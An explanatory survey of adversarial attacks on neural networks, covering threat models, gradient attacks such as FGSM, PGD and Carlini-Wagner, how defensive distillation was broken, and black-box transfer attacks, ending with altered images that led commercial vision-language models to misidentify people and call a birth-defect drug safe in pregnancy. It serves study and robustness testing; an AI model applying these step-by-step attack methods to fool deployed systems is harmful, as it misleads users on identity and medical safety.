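# Adversarial attacks on deep neural networks, how robustness is tested, and how the field differs from adversarial bandits

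## What an adversarial example is and where the research began

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard demonstration, a deep neural network (a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, whose settings come from training on examples) labels a photograph correctly. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the same network labels the picture an ostrich. Researchers have known of such failures in deep networks since 2013, and in simpler models such as spam filters for about ten years longer, but they have not found a way to prevent them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still count the lack of robust classification as a major failure of machine learning in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential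 misalignment*.

Researchers study adversarial examples partly because people who send spam or write malware gain from fooling filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two other reasons. A deliberate search for failures exposes worst cases that random testing would miss, and the gap between human and machine performance is far wider under attack than on ordinary test images.

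### Classifier, loss and gradient

Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class in a fixed set. The class with the highest score is the label, written C(x). In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

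The loss L(x, y) measures the network's error. It is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p(y | x), which is about 0.11 if the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1. Training adjusts the network's internal constants, called weights, to lower the average loss over the training images.

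An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

Anyone who can compute the gradient therefore knows which way to change each pixel to make the network's answer worse. This takes little computation, because training does nearly the same calculation at every step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in that direction.

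### Measuring the size of a change

The change δ is called the perturbation, and two norms are commonly used to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). A norm-bounded attack must keep the chosen norm at or below a budget ε and the altered pixel values between 0 and 1.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, moving each up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, set the budget at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

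An ℓ2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few values or spread it across many. With the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range and leave the rest untouched, or change all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each. A network may resist one kind of change and fail against the other, so a robustness figure needs its norm and ε to be interpretable.

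The norm is a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing, which nobody can define exactly. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets small enough that the true label stays the same. Other tasks need other limits. A malware author can add as much code as needed, provided the program still does its harm, so a small ε poorly represents the attacker's real constraint.

### Threat models

A claim of robustness is about a particular attacker, and a threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues regard a threat model as necessary for doing science, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If researchers claim that their defence withstands perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.5, fooling it with a longer one is informative but does not refute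 the claim.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a formula for each. Slightly rewritten, they are C(x + δ) ≠ y for an untargeted attack and C(x + δ) = y* for a targeted one, where y* is the chosen label. Targeted attacks are harder whenever there are more than two classes. In malware detection, only one direction may matter, since the defender worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

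A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only see the model's outputs, or must work from another model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that the method may be public and only something small and replaceable, like a key, may stay secret. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the converse does not hold. Even black-box attackers usually have some prior knowledge. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on.

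Adversarial examples are used to attack a model that has finished training, which security researchers call evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the finished model works normally until an input carries a particular mark, and then gives the label the attacker chose. For example, it might label a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies evasion and poisoning separately. They also need different defences, because checking the training data does nothing against evasion.

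### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the label stays correct under every perturbation that the threat model permits. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · #{ i : C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where # counts the images that meet the condition. The permitted perturbations include δ = 0, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

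Robustness is hard to verify because it must hold for every permitted change to an image. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images around a single photograph can have nearly 3,800 digits, far too many to test. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means researchers know of no polynomial-time method for it. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

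Researchers instead search for a perturbation that changes the label, usually by following the gradient. If they find one, the network is not robust on that image. If they find none, either none exists or the search was too weak, and the result alone does not show which. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. A better attack may later succeed on 650, which would lower the figure to 25% although the network has not changed. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, and establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

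The upper limit on robust accuracy is enough to establish the true value only when it is zero. Salvatore and colleagues tested a network of a standard design, trained without any defence, that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attack at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 0%.

### From spam filters to deep networks

The first systematic work was on spam filters. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear classifier. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks the message if the total is too high. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked what a spammer could achieve by sending test messages and seeing which ones the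 filter blocked.

In Lowd and Meek's model, a spammer has an ideal message, and every departure from it makes the message less valuable to the spammer. The spammer must find a message that passes the filter with close to the smallest possible loss of value, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Lowd and Meek proved that when features vary continuously, the spammer can get as close to the minimum loss as desired. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The spammer then uses further queries to measure the weights of the other features, and changes the one that has the most effect relative to the value lost.

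Features that are only present or absent, like words, are harder. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, but the spammer does not need to know which words do. Starting from a message that passes the filter, the algorithm repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two changes with a different one, as long as the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that when all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

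They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against one type of filter and 10 against another, and in the worst case it took 50% more changes than the optimum. The search was slow, with medians of 261,000 and 119,000 queries, but using only the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

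For some years it seemed possible that nonlinear classifiers would be safer than linear ones. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files, tried the most aggressive evasion they could devise and got only 0.025% of such files past a nonlinear version. They had no rigorous explanation for this, but the attack suited linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, replaced it with an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score. Each step changes the file's features in the direction that makes it look less malicious, and if the total change exceeds a set distance, the algorithm brings it back to that limit.

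They tested it on PDF detectors that count keywords in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files. The neural networks at first appeared much more secure, because their score was almost flat around most malicious files and the search stalled without a gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that drew the search towards known legitimate files, and evasion became much more frequent. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so a weak attack can make a detector look more secure than it is, as happened in the first run.

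Christian Szegedy's group arrived at the same phenomenon from another direction and at about the same time. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting to see the background or the shape of the object change. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave these images the name adversarial examples. Their formulation was

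minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = y* and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

which they solved approximately, with a standard optimisation routine, by trading the size of δ against the loss for the target label y*. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a close and visually similar image that the network misclassified. On AlexNet, the leading photograph classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255. Random noise has nothing like this effect. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none.

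Szegedy and colleagues also found that images altered to fool one network also fool others. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to fool a network from one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% on networks from the other half, a modest increase over the 2% to 3% caused by random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by about two-thirds, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the larger size still caused under 3%. These were small networks on an easy task, but the result already meant that keeping a model's weights secret would not be enough to protect it.

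### The other meaning of "adversarial"

An older line of research, on bandit problems, uses the word "adversarial" differently. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and after each choice learns only the reward of the arm it chose. The learner's regret is the total reward of the best single arm in hindsight minus the total the learner collected. If one arm would have given 60 over a hundred rounds and the other 45, and the learner collected 52 by switching between them, its regret is 8. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys two versions of the problem. In the stochastic version, each arm's rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In the nonstochastic version, also called adversarial, the rewards may follow any sequence,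 and algorithms such as Exp3 still keep the average regret per round small.

In research on neural networks, "adversarial" thus refers to an attacker, who succeeds by finding one input that an already trained model gets wrong. In bandit research, it refers to the assumption that the learner could meet the worst possible sequence of rewards while it is still learning, whether or not anyone is choosing those rewards. For example, a shop that tries out different prices faces an adversarial bandit problem if demand shifts in ways that no fixed distribution describes, even though none of its customers is trying to harm it.

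## Attacks that use the network's gradients

An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can use a formula to compute the worst permitted perturbation exactly. The fast gradient sign method applies the same formula to a neural network, where the result is only an approximation. Most later gradient attacks are attempts to improve on that approximation.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the n values in an image by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the size of the total:

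s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who may change each value by at most ε wants to push s as high as possible. Each value contributes separately, so the best plan is to raise xᵢ by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. In symbols, δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The score then rises by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out what follows from this. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, while the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

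A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual ε is 8/255. If every weight has size 0.01, changing one value by ε shifts the score by about 0.0003, and changing all of them in the right directions shifts it by about 0.96. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability mostly cancels out, and its typical effect (the standard deviation) is ε · m · √n, or about 0.017. The attack is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of √3072, or about 55. This factor grows with the size of the image, and would be about 518 for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels.

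A neural network has no single list of weights w, but close to a given image the gradient of the loss does the same job. The fast gradient sign method therefore sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is that gradient. For a targeted attack, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the matching formula, δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y*)), which lowers the loss for the chosen label y* instead of raising it for the correct one. Either version needs one gradient computation per image.

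The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to it with ε = 0.007, which in GoogLeNet's units is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

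On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a simple linear model with one score per digit got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits at this seemingly large budget because nearly every pixel in MNIST is either black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave too much like linear models, but there are now several competing explanations.

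The fast gradient sign method takes a single full-size step using the gradient at the starting point. If the loss curves within the budget, that step may end at an input the network still classifies correctly, so an evaluation that relies on the method can badly overestimate robustness. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, for example, reported 70% accuracy under this attack at ε = 0.7. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

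### Projected gradient descent

A remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues tried this before Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
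3. Move any value that is now more than ε from its original back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times. Then, if the computing budget allows, restart from a new random point.

The second and third steps together are

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. Take a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. Changes elsewhere in the image may later make its gradient negative, and then it comes down again. The fast gradient sign method would have set it to 108 or 92 at once and left it there. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead steps along the gradient itself, rescaled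 to length α, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

This climb may stop on a lower peak instead of reaching the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended almost as far apart as random points, but at nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

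### How a badly set attack flatters a weak network

Anyone running PGD has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. A bad choice of any of these weakens the attack, which inflates the measured robust accuracy.

With too few steps, an attack stops before it has raised the loss as far as it could. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Further steps tend to lower accuracy less. For another defended CIFAR-10 network, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 test images.

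Restarts help because an attack only has to succeed once. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an image as robust only if no step of any restart produces a wrong label. But extra restarts can add little. In that paper, going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

Step size is harder to set, since small steps get stuck on the nearest peak and large ones overshoot. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared several fixed sizes on a range of defences and found that the best one varied from network to network. A step of 2ε, which can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, was usually a poor choice. It worked best on a few defences, probably because they had made the loss so uneven that a partly random search was more effective than climbing in smaller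 steps. These results led to Auto-PGD, a version that sets its own step size.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attack's settings can make test results very misleading. The paper examined two defences that need little computation and act on the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different training images. Many papers at the time tested defences using PGD with default settings, which on MNIST meant 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. Mosbach and colleagues began with those settings, then used 200 steps about twenty times as large, and finally added 10,000 restarts.

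| MNIST network | Default settings | Larger and more steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The default attack's forty steps of 0.01 are enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget, so limited distance does not explain why it failed. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found many separate peaks, and for some images only a lucky starting point led to an adversarial example. The finding that all runs end at about the same loss therefore holds for the networks Mądry and colleagues studied but not for some defences. Adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples, held up far better, though its figure still fell by 7 points.

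The choice of loss matters most when a network is very confident. Cross-entropy is then almost flat, and if the computer rounds its gradient to zero, the attack cannot change the input. The usual alternative is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other classes. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, accuracy under attack was nearly the same with either loss, at 45.8% with cross-entropy and 46.8% with the gap. Against defensive distillation, the attack worked with the gap but not with cross-entropy.

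### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD takes the budget as given and looks for the worst image within it. Other attacks look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013 with a slow general-purpose optimiser. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a much faster way, which again starts from a linear classifier. If a two-class classifier decides by whether s(x) = w·x + b is positive or negative, the shortest route to the other class runs straight across the boundary:

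δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a linear two-class classifier with score s(x) and weight vector w, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂. With a score of 3 and a weight vector of length 6, that length is 0.5. For a network with many classes, DeepFool treats the logits as linear around the current image, finds the rival class with the nearest boundary, and moves the image to that boundary. It repeats this from the new point until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

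On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean norm and took about a second each. The older optimiser's averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds each. The fast gradient sign method's averaged 12%, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel by the full ε, and the experimenters used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

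DeepFool heads for whichever boundary looks nearest and has no guarantee of finding the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found shorter ones by putting the distance and the wrong label into a single objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠y* Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)y* , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and y* is the target class. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other class has a larger logit than the target, and zero once the target's logit is the largest. After that, only the distance term affects the optimisation, and the optimiser shrinks δ until the target's logit is only just the largest. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other by at least κ.

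The constant c sets the balance between keeping δ short and changing the label. If c is too small, the label never changes. If it is too large, the optimiser gives too little weight to the length of δ, which ends up longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values per image with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. They kept pixel values valid by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising v without limits. Finally, they rounded to whole pixel values. The perturbations were so small that rounding could undo the label change, so they restored it with a further search that adjusted single pixel values.

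Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. On MNIST with random targets, the logit gap always succeeded, with an average distance of 3.47. The same gap computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average distance of 4.35. They attributed the larger distance to cross-entropy's gradient, which was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

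On CIFAR-10, their attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. Their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, though no image took more than a few minutes. Its advantage was much smaller in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, it averaged 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the older method of repeated sign steps when they searched for the smallest ε at which that method worked.

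A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy at one ε, while a smallest-perturbation attack gives a distance for each image, from which robust accuracy can be calculated at any ε. For example, if a smallest-perturbation attack fools a network on five images at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, robust accuracy is at most 40% at ε = 0.5 and at most 20% at ε = 0.7. The distances are also upper limits, because a stronger attack might find smaller perturbations. The fixed-budget approach takes less compute when only one ε matters, and is much easier to use during training, which needs new adversarial examples at every step.

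### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test a particular defence. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It changes the last stage of the network, the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same design then trains on those probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when using the second network. The richer labels were meant to prevent overfitting and remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to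 lie.

The procedure mostly inflated the logits. To give confident answers when the softmax divides the logits by 100, the second network had to learn logits about 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At temperature 1, a class that trails by 200 gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds both the probability and the gradient of the loss to zero. Attacks that followed that gradient could not move from their starting points, although adversarial examples were still close by.

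Dividing the logits by T before the softmax was enough to make the older optimisation-based attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made this change and two minor ones to another standard attack, which then reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own attack uses logits directly, so it didn't need the change. It succeeded on every image in each of the three norms they tried. With the defence, the average distance between the original and adversarial images grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so distillation may have added a little real robustness.

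In the original tests of defensive distillation on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. This pattern would appear if a higher temperature gave more protection, but also if it only made the gradient vanish more completely. Researchers now call this kind of failure obfuscated gradients, and it recurs in many later defences. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

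### Chosen targets and universal perturbations

The results of an attack depend heavily on the choice of target. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32 to get any wrong label, 0.96 to get a randomly chosen one and 2.22 to get the label the network considered least likely. The fast gradient sign method reached a random target on only 2% of images, while repeated small steps reached it on 99%. Robust accuracy measured with random targets is therefore likely to be too high, because an image that can't be pushed towards the chosen label may still be easy to push towards another. The most thorough untargeted attack tries every wrong label in turn and keeps the successful result closest to the original image, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

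All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change the network's label for most images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training images. Whenever adding v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, adds that change to v, and projects v back to within the size limit. It repeats these passes until v changes enough labels.

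Universal perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 out of 255, changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. An attacker can prepare such a perturbation in advance and add it to a new image without computing any more gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images with universal perturbations added, but a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

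### Which methods are still in use

PGD and attacks derived from it are still used for most robustness testing in 2025 and 2026. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), tests defences on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, using PGD, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, and AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. The fast gradient sign method is still used in teaching and in forms of adversarial training that need little compute, but it has been considered a poor test of robustness for years. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) already advised strongly against using it for that purpose.

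Carlini and Wagner's full attack is slow and now serves mainly as a baseline, but faster attacks commonly use their idea of working with gaps between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents a successor to DeepFool that pulls each step back towards the original image and adds random restarts. This attack is one of the four in AutoAttack. Gradient attacks are also used on language models. Robey's experiments include GCG, which uses gradients to decide which pieces of a prompt to replace. An attacker can run GCG directly only on models whose weights are available.

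## Attacks that use only queries or a substitute model

An attacker who lacks a network's weights cannot compute its gradient, which PGD and similar attacks need. The attacker can instead use the gradient of a substitute network to alter an image, which may then also fool the target. Another option is to send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to find which changes help. This search is slower when the target returns only the final label instead of a score for every class.

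### Training a substitute

Szegedy and colleagues had found that images altered to fool one network sometimes fool another, but they had plenty of labelled digits to train both networks on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker doesn't need a large labelled dataset and can use the target network to label images. The attacker trains a substitute network F as follows.

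1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit, and choose an ordinary network design for F.
2. Send every image x in the set to the target and record the label that comes back.
3. Train F on these labels.
4. For each image, add a new one to the set, x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F(x) is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave. Then return to the second step.

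The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues tried adding random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on uploaded MNIST images. To train a substitute, the attackers drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, which gave them 6,400 labelled images. The substitute labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images altered by running the fast gradient sign method on it with ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's classifier. When the attackers started from 150 MNIST test images instead, the substitute's accuracy rose to 81.20% and the share of altered images that fooled MetaMind's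 classifier rose to 84.24%. A substitute that classifies poorly can therefore still be useful to an attacker, as long as its decision boundaries are close to the target's.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced the number of queries to 800 and fooled classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services with 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs. It also found that altered inputs transfer between different kinds of model, such as from neural networks to decision trees. These targets were easier to fool than most commercial systems because the attackers had supplied the training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that this Google service trained models on customers' own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision came already trained on data that outsiders had never seen.

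A defence that only hides the target's gradient does not stop a substitute attack, since the attacker takes the gradient from the substitute.

### Why several substitutes work better than one

An attacker can also use public networks to prepare an altered image before sending the target any queries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. When they altered the photographs to get any wrong label from one network, the other networks labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. When they altered the photographs to get a specific wrong label from one network, another network gave that label to at most 4% of them.

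Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once by raising the average probability the networks gave to the chosen label. The fifth network, which they had not attacked, gave that label to between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which of the five it was. When they accepted any wrong label, the fifth network labelled at most 6% of the images correctly.

The geometry partly explains these results. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, so a very small step along one network's gradient should have little effect on another. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the labels on a plane through one photograph, the boundary around the correct label lay in nearly the same place for all five networks, so a long enough step crossed it in every network. One network also had a small region of wrong labels close to the photograph, and an image in that region would fool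 only that network. Attacking four networks at once steers the search away from such regions. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's, perhaps because the substitutes had learned from the target's labels.

These perturbations were large, as the targeted images made with four networks differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of about 30 out of 255, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service with an unknown model and a different set of labels. They judged that 76% of the images made with four networks got labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% got labels close to the target label. For images made with a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%.

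### Transfer to vision-language models

The same technique works on commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several public CLIP models as substitutes. CLIP models turn images and pieces of text into vectors, placing a picture close to its description. The attack looks for an image whose vectors are close to those of a target picture or phrase t:

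maximise Σ_f cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the CLIP models f and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They ran 15,000 steps of PGD, usually with ε = 8/255, and randomly transformed the image during the search so that the result would transfer better.

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities so that each resembled each of the other nine to the CLIP models, giving 90 images. Four commercial models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the intended wrong person in 22% to 54%. The test excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people. In another test, the researchers altered a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six models called it safe during pregnancy on all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the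 drug and gave a warning.

The drug picture needed a budget of 32/255 because the models can read the text on a package. Larger budgets also make the changes easier for people to see, and even at 8/255 some altered pictures had visible patterns. At 4/255, the attack almost never produced the intended celebrity's name. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks that make a model misperceive a picture transfer much more reliably than pictures designed to make a model break its rules. They suggest the perturbations work by adding features of the target concept, which other models also recognise.

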